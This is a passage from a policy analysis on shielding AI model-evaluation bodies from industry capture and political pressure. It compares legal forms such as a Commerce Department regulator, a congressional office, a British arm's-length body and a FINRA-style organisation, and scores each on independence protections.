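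Strict rules can also be a sign of capture, because they may keep out new competitors. Thomas warns that established developers would want to draw the line between regulated and unregulated companies to their own advantage, so he would leave that decision to a government agency.

An institute that publishes reports can check for industry influence by comparing drafts with final versions. Developers should be able to correct mistakes. But if their comments make reports milder 30 times and never make them harsher, something is probably wrong, even if each change looked sensible at the time.

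### Waiting periods before industry jobs

American law mostly restricts what former officials do in their new jobs. The rules focus on attempts to influence former colleagues in government, as the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments* explains. They would let an evaluator go to work for a developer immediately after testing its model. The rule for bank examiners is better suited to AI. Since 2004, a senior examiner who spent at least two of their last 12 months in government in charge of examining a bank may not work for that bank for a year after leaving.

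Even that rule leaves most of the financial incentive to move. Suppose an evaluator earns $195,200 and could earn $976,000 at a developer. Over five years, the move would bring in about $3.9 million more, or $2.9 million more if the evaluator had to spend the first year without pay. A longer wait would reduce the incentive further, but few researchers would accept one because their knowledge goes out of date quickly.

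Critics usually object that waiting periods discourage good people from applying. Drexel LeBow's summary puts the loss from tighter rules at only 0.14 percent of the federal government's labour supply. That estimate covers accountants, lawyers and inspectors as well as scientists, and an AI researcher with several offers would probably be more easily deterred. An institute could reduce the problem by paying staff during the wait and applying it only to moves to developers whose models they had personally tested.

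Restrictions on staff after they leave should depend on the work they did, because a salary threshold is easy to avoid. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that after a 2007 law barred highly paid congressional staff who became lobbyists from contacting their former employers for a year, staff began keeping their pay just below the threshold. At the British institute, nearly half of a top researcher's pay is an allowance, so a threshold based on base salary would miss many of the people the rule should cover.

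Staff hired from industry need a matching rule. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports that regulators' favouritism towards a former employer fades over time. An institute could therefore keep new staff away from their former employer's models for a year or two, then let them apply their knowledge to those models.

### Disclosing interests and selling shares

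Disclosure sometimes works well. In 2021 journalists read the financial disclosures of two regional Fed presidents, Robert Kaplan and Eric Rosengren, and reported that both had traded actively while the Fed was supporting markets during the pandemic. Both men soon left. The Fed then banned its senior officials from buying individual shares.

But disclosure can make advisers less careful. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated even more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers did not discount the advice enough.

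An institute should therefore make evaluators sell shares in any company whose results their work could affect, including the main chip makers and cloud providers. Evaluators who can't easily sell their shares in a private developer should not test that developer or its direct rivals until they sell.

### Several evaluators

Having more than one evaluator helps only if the developer can't choose among them. Suppose five honest evaluators each have an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model. If the developer can try all five and publish only the best result, its chance of getting a pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in 2009 that credit ratings could become inflated this way without any agency cheating, and that the problem gets worse as the product becomes harder to assess.

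Competition for customers also tempts evaluators to cheat. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as Fitch, a third large rating agency, gained business, its two established rivals gave higher ratings, and these became worse at predicting which companies would default. In March 2007 Countrywide, then a huge mortgage lender, changed its legal status to move to a regulator that had a gentler reputation and depended on fees from the companies it supervised. Countrywide nearly failed within a year, and Congress abolished the regulator in 2010.

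American state banks offer a better model. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting them on a fixed schedule. The Hoover Institution's *Evidence on the Revolving Door, Regulatory Capture, and Policy Inconsistencies* describes how Amit Seru and his colleagues used this rotation to compare the two groups of examiners. Federal examiners were much tougher on the same banks. Because the banks could not choose which examiner came next, the comparison revealed the state examiners' leniency.

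The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) applies this idea to private AI auditors. A federal clearinghouse would accredit them, collect fees from developers and decide which auditor checks which company. Good experimental evidence supports this approach. Esther Duflo and co-authors worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. For about half of the roughly 470 factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

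AI audits are harder to verify than chimney inspections, because a second auditor may honestly disagree with the first. The federation's fees would also be voluntary, so a developer that disliked its auditor could leave. The scheme needs a law that makes payment compulsory and requires publication of every result.

### A public majority on the board

A board with more public members than industry members can outvote the companies only if the public members are independent of those companies. Each of the twelve regional Fed banks has nine directors, six of whom are supposed to represent the public. Commercial banks elect three of those six as well as the three who represent banks, so they choose a majority of the board, which Demos' *Regulatory Capture New York Fed* criticizes. In 2010, Congress reduced the conflict of interest by barring the three directors who represent banks from voting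 on the regional bank's president.

Nguyen and colleagues describe another weakness, "composition drift", in which conflicts of interest among a board's public members change until the board no longer puts the public first. A professor might join a board with no ties to industry and later accept a research grant from a developer. Members should have to declare such changes and leave if the new interest is large enough.

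Thomas would require new independent members to have the support of most industry members and most sitting independent members, because he wants people the industry respects. But this would give developers a veto over the people who are supposed to restrain them, and they would block the most effective critics first. Instead, developers could comment publicly on candidates, and a legislative committee could make the choice.

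### Industry money and safety standards

Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing tools, but don't want the companies' money to influence the process that defines "safe" and "tested".

Accounting shows why the definition needs this protection. In 2001 the foundation behind international accounting standards, whose trustees were chaired by former Fed chairman Paul Volcker, asked the energy company Enron for $500,000 over five years. An auditor wrote that Enron wanted to know whether the money would bring "formal or informal access" to the standard-setting process. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal that December. The next year Congress replaced voluntary contributions to the American standard setter with a compulsory fee on listed companies.

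That remedy still used the industry's money, but companies could no longer threaten to withhold it. A similar levy should also be safe enough for funding day-to-day testing. Thomas would collect it from the providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer would have much leverage.

The case for using only public money is stronger for a body that decides how much danger is acceptable, because that is a political choice and even an indirect obligation to the industry could discredit it. Funding this work publicly would also cost little, since a few dozen people can write standards, while running the tests takes expensive computers and specialists.

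## Choosing a legal form for an AI evaluation body

Rules on tenure, money, publication and access have to fit the evaluation body's legal form. A minister can reorganise an office inside a ministry with a memo, but abolishing a separate statutory body usually takes a vote in the legislature. The table lists six forms in use or under discussion.

| Form | Who supports it | Status in early December 2026 |
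|---|---|---|
| Office inside a ministry or executive | The British and American governments and the European Commission, which each run one | In operation |
| Statutory arm's-length body | The Tony Blair Institute, for Britain | Not adopted |
| Regulator in the US Commerce Department | Sponsors of the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals | Two bills and a draft in Congress, none of them law |
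| Office serving Congress | None of the three proposals, though the Supreme Court's rulings leave room for it | An idea without a bill |
| FINRA-style organisation | Google, Demis Hassabis and Mark Thomas | White House review reported in July, no law |
| Licensed private evaluators | Sponsors of FRONTIER and MONITOR | Some evaluators already work voluntarily, but federal licences need a law |

### Ministry offices and arm's-length bodies

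Britain and the United States both set up their institutes without waiting for legislation. The main advantages of an office inside a ministry are that it can be set up quickly and is close to the people who make decisions. But ministers can change its tasks, leaders and publications just as quickly.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have given the American centre a basis in statute. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the centre would have written voluntary standards, and for three years the law would have overridden state rules on developing AI models. Members of both parties objected. House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding the states a "non-starter",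 according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

An arm's-length body has its own leadership and legal duties, and a ministry funds it but does not run it day to day. In September 2024 the Tony Blair Institute proposed this form for the British institute, AISI, with "operational freedom and limited political control". Press reports at the time said the government planned to make this change in an AI bill. More than two years later, AISI is still a directorate of a department.

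The Tony Blair Institute's proposal draws on two British precedents. The National Data Guardian, which advises on the use of patients' records, is independent of the health department by statute, and a separate regulator holds the enforcement powers. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was also supposed to become independent but never did, and the Tony Blair Institute thinks this made it less effective. The proposal would therefore put AISI's independence into law instead of relying on a promise.

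The plan would also narrow AISI's work to developing methods and standards, and to testing models where that advanced the science. Private firms would do much of the routine checking, which would free up scarce staff but could let developers choose their own evaluators. A statute would not make the body permanent either. In March 2025 the British government announced that it would abolish NHS England, the arm's-length body that runs the health service, and return its work to a ministry.

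### Three proposals for a regulator in the Commerce Department

The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations, with the power to block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place. They differ mainly in who does the testing and how much a developer must prove before release.

FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on private organisations to assess developers. Obernolte introduced the original bill on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

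The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how much depends on details. The commerce secretary would appoint the regulator's head, an under secretary, without a Senate vote. The strictest duties would apply to developers that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. The under secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so a lenient official could exempt companies from these duties, and a stricter successor would need Congress to restore them. The under secretary would, however, have to review the thresholds every two years and publish the reasoning.

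Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a press release that Targeted News Service carried. The Act would also rely on private evaluators, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and it is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes the Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, as saying the bill would bring in "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before the developers used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

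The draft would also let the US institute require limits on how fast a developer's models improve. Hashim and colleagues think these limits could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Such a limit is a political choice, so a legislature should set it or at least write a specific test for it.

Most of the SAFE AI Act, including most of its new testing rules, would take effect only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary would almost immediately gain emergency powers to halt a model. That gap matters because test results appear to have had little influence on the US government's decision to block Anthropic's models in 2026.

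None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills had passed committees by mid-September, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next Congress.

Other legislators would put the work elsewhere. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September, Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) described Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. A cabinet department would have more influence in government than the present US institute, but the president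 could dismiss its head just as easily.

### An office serving Congress

*Trump v. Slaughter* seems to leave Congress free to protect officials who only investigate and report to it. The closest existing model is the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending and programmes for legislators. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. To fill the post, a commission of congressional leaders from both parties recommends candidates, the president nominates one and the Senate votes on the nominee.

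An AI office modeled on the GAO could test models, publish the results and testify about them, and no cabinet member could stop it. The GAO publishes most of its reports, though the legislators who asked for a report can delay its release for up to 30 days. The AI office could not block a model or fine a developer.

It would also need money from Congress every year. In 2025 a House committee voted to cut the GAO's budget by almost half, while the GAO was finding that the Trump administration had unlawfully withheld funds. Congress eventually kept the budget flat.

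Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise legislators on science and technology, and gave it a board with six members from each chamber, split evenly between the parties. A new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995, saving about $22 million a year. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it still exists in law but has no staff or money.

### How FINRA works

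The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that regulates American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government's financial markets regulator. Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that a brokerage firm must belong to FINRA to trade securities, so it cannot escape a strict rule by leaving. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

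FINRA drafts its own rules, but major changes go out for public comment and need the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months. Minor changes take effect at once, though the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. FINRA also inspects firms and can fine them, suspend them or permanently bar them from the business. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Self-regulation has failed badly at times. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that Nasdaq dealers rarely quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, and FINRA's predecessor had not stopped it. The SEC later demanded more public representation on the predecessor's board. Christie and Schultz could detect the pattern because price quotes were public. If an AI body kept its test results private,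 outsiders would have nothing similar to examine.

### A FINRA for frontier developers

A developer that spends longer on safety releases its models later and may lose customers to rivals. Thomas argues that binding rules for every frontier developer would remove this disadvantage, and that the companies' own experts could update the rules faster than a legislature could. Under this proposal, Congress would exempt safety coordination from competition law. The organisation could also pay market salaries, which Thomas puts at roughly $1 million a year for good AI engineers.

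The design changed between articles published in April and July 2026. In the first, each company had a seat on the board, and a new agency supervised the organisation. In the second, the companies elected their governors together, so that no single firm could steer the rules towards its own interests, and independent governors outnumbered the companies' governors by two or three. In this version, the supervisor would be built from the US institute's testing staff, which would separate from NIST. NIST would keep the institute's work on standards and its assessments of foreign models.

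The July version gives governors staggered terms of more than four years and lets only the board remove them. If the organisation failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervisor could write one. Models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even if the developer planned to use them only internally.

This form gained powerful support in the summer of 2026. Google's June plan used the FINRA structure, and in July Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a standards body operating by the end of the year. Days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing a plan for such a regulator under the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. Thomas doubts that the SEC is the right supervisor, because it lacks the expertise and security arrangements to judge tests for cyber or biological threats. None of the three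 proposals in Congress in December would create a FINRA-style body.

Thomas expects a private board to be safe from dismissal by the president. That is plausible, but it depends on who appoints the board. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board that oversees American auditors as part of the government and contrasted it with private self-regulatory organisations. The SEC appoints that board's members, and it pushed out the board's chairs in 2021 and 2025. Under the July design, Congress might name the first independent governors in the statute, and the supervisor could veto later ones. A court might decide that such a board was no longer private.

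A private body is also limited in what it can do alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI organisation might similarly need its supervisor's consent before taking a model off the market, and the supervisor would answer to the president.

Many campaigners object to letting the industry regulate itself. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in signing a letter to Senate leaders, asking that the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. Jacobs made the same point when she presented the SAFE AI outline: "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception."

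Nguyen and colleagues accept the FINRA form as reasonable but expect allied governments to hesitate to trust an American body funded by AI companies. They would reserve seats for allies and public interest groups. They also warn that a body with early access to every developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, a danger any central testing agency would face.

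Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, but says it has never done so. Congress has, however, gone part of the way with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is funded by fees from those banks, and pays its staff outside the usual federal scale. But the office pays no one $1 million, and Congress would find it hard to defend a public salary that high.

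### Private evaluators with a government licence

A government can also license private organisations to do the testing. Under the July version of FRONTIER, an applicant would have to prove its independence from the AI industry, disclose its funding sources and submit its methods for approval. It would lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make, which gives evaluators a good reason to report weaknesses in writing.

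The standard it would apply is more troubling, because it would treat a developer's precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A private firm would then be weighing medical advances against a chance of mass deaths, which is a political choice rather than a measurement.

Licensed evaluators would also need methods they can trust. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan because it requires audits and severe-risk evaluations that rely on methods nobody has yet developed. The government would have to check the evaluators too, and Thomas points out that a licensing body could do this only by running its own tests, which would repeat much of the work it had handed over.

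The White House has acted without waiting for a licensing law. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Because the developers would do the hiring, they could favour a lenient auditor.

### Four forms scored on six protections

The table rates four legal forms using the method economists use to score central bank laws, from 0 (no legal protection) to 1 (strong legal protection). A form scores 1 for distance from industry if developers do not pay the body, sit on its board or choose its evaluators.

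The Commerce column follows the SAFE AI draft, with the rules on appointment and developers' safety plans from the July version of FRONTIER. The British column follows the Tony Blair Institute's proposal. The congressional column describes a body whose head would have the comptroller general's protections and a legal right to demand models. The last column follows the FINRA-style design from July. Where a proposal leaves something open, the score is based on the usual rule for such bodies.

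These scores are illustrative judgments, and they measure law, not practice.

| | Commerce regulator | British arm's-length body | Office serving Congress | FINRA-style organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | 0: the commerce secretary alone chooses the head | 0.25: a minister chooses after an open competition | 1: congressional leaders, the president and the Senate share the choice | 0.75: the board chooses, but the government has a veto |
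| Dismissal | 0: the president can dismiss the head at will | 0.5: a minister can dismiss the head, but only on legal grounds | 0.75: Congress must pass a resolution, though the permitted grounds are broad | 1: only the board can remove its members |
| Budget | 0: Congress votes every year and the department divides the money | 0.25: a ministry pays a grant from a budget set for several years | 0.25: Congress votes every year, but the president cannot alter the request | 0.75: a levy pays, within legal limits and with the supervisor's approval |
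| Publication | 0.25: developers publish safety plans, but the department controls its own findings | 0.5: the body may inform the public, but has no deadline | 0.75: the office publishes, after a delay of up to 30 days | 0.25: the public can comment on rules, but the body need not publish results |
| Model access | 1: evaluators inside the companies see even internal models | 0.25: the body cannot punish a refusal | 0.5: the office can demand models, but others must enforce the demand | 1: developers cannot deploy a model until it passes the tests |
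| Distance from industry | 1: public money and public evaluators | 0.75: public money, perhaps with industry contributions | 1: public money and public evaluators | 0.25: companies bear some of the cost, elect governors and can reject independent ones |

With equal weights, the office serving Congress scores

(1 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 1) ÷ 6 = 0.71

An AI body may need access and distance from industry more than a central bank does. Doubling the weight on those two items changes the calculation to

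(1 + 0.75 + 0.25 + 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) ÷ 8 = 0.72

| Form | Equal weights | Rank | Access and distance doubled | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office serving Congress | 0.71 | 1 | 0.72 | 1 |
| FINRA-style organisation | 0.67 | 2 | 0.66 | 2 |
| British arm's-length body | 0.42 | 3 | 0.44 | 4 |
| Commerce regulator | 0.38 | 4 | 0.53 | 3 |

The top two forms keep their ranks, but the Commerce regulator moves above the British body because it can see every model. For comparison, an office like the present US institute would average 0.17, scoring 0 on everything except distance from industry.

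The congressional office ranks first only if it has the right to demand models, and no court has considered whether Congress could give that right to an office with a protected head. Without that right, the office's access score would fall to 0 and its average to 0.63, or 0.59 with the doubled weights. The FINRA-style organisation would then rank first on both calculations.

Careful drafting can matter more than the choice of form. The British body would match the congressional office on both calculations if Parliament made three changes. It would have to give a House of Commons committee a veto over appointing and dismissing the body's head (0.75 on each item), set fixed publication dates (1), and make testing a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain, with another authority enforcing this (0.75). Senate confirmation, a levy and fixed publication dates would also raise a Commerce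 regulator's score, but its score for dismissal would stay at 0 after *Slaughter*.

An average independence score can also hide a single weakness serious enough to close an institution. The Office of Technology Assessment had a carefully balanced board, but that did not keep it open after Congress stopped funding it.

### What each form gives up

A Commerce regulator would have the strongest powers, but the officials using them would have the least protection from political pressure. A president who wanted to help one developer or punish another could replace the regulator's head and then control both the tests and the power to block. The department's traditional job of promoting American industry adds to the risk.

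An arm's-length body in Britain would be less close to ministers. AISI needed a minister's help in the autumn of 2026, when the American government was keeping new models from it. A more independent institute might have waited longer for that help, or found ministers less willing to make a diplomatic effort for a body that had just embarrassed them.

Congress could probably protect the head of its own evaluation office from dismissal, but the office could not block an AI model's release. A majority that disliked the office's findings could also defund it without dismissing anyone. Intelligence about attackers would make the office's tests more realistic, but it might struggle to get this intelligence because the agencies that hold it answer to the president.

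A FINRA-style organisation would not be subject to the annual vote, but it would depend on the firms to pay part of its costs, lend it experts and help write its rules. It would have perhaps a dozen members, compared with FINRA's 3,000. Thomas argues that the public could watch so few companies more easily, but each would have far more influence over the organisation than any single broker has over FINRA.

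Licensed private evaluators could start work sooner than a new agency, since some already exist. But a government that bought all its testing from them might lose the staff it needs to tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

A legislature could combine two forms. An office serving Congress could measure models and publish the results, while a Commerce regulator decided which models to block. The regulator would then find it harder to hide the evidence behind its decisions. But the two bodies would compete for the same few experts, and developers would have to give both access to unreleased models.
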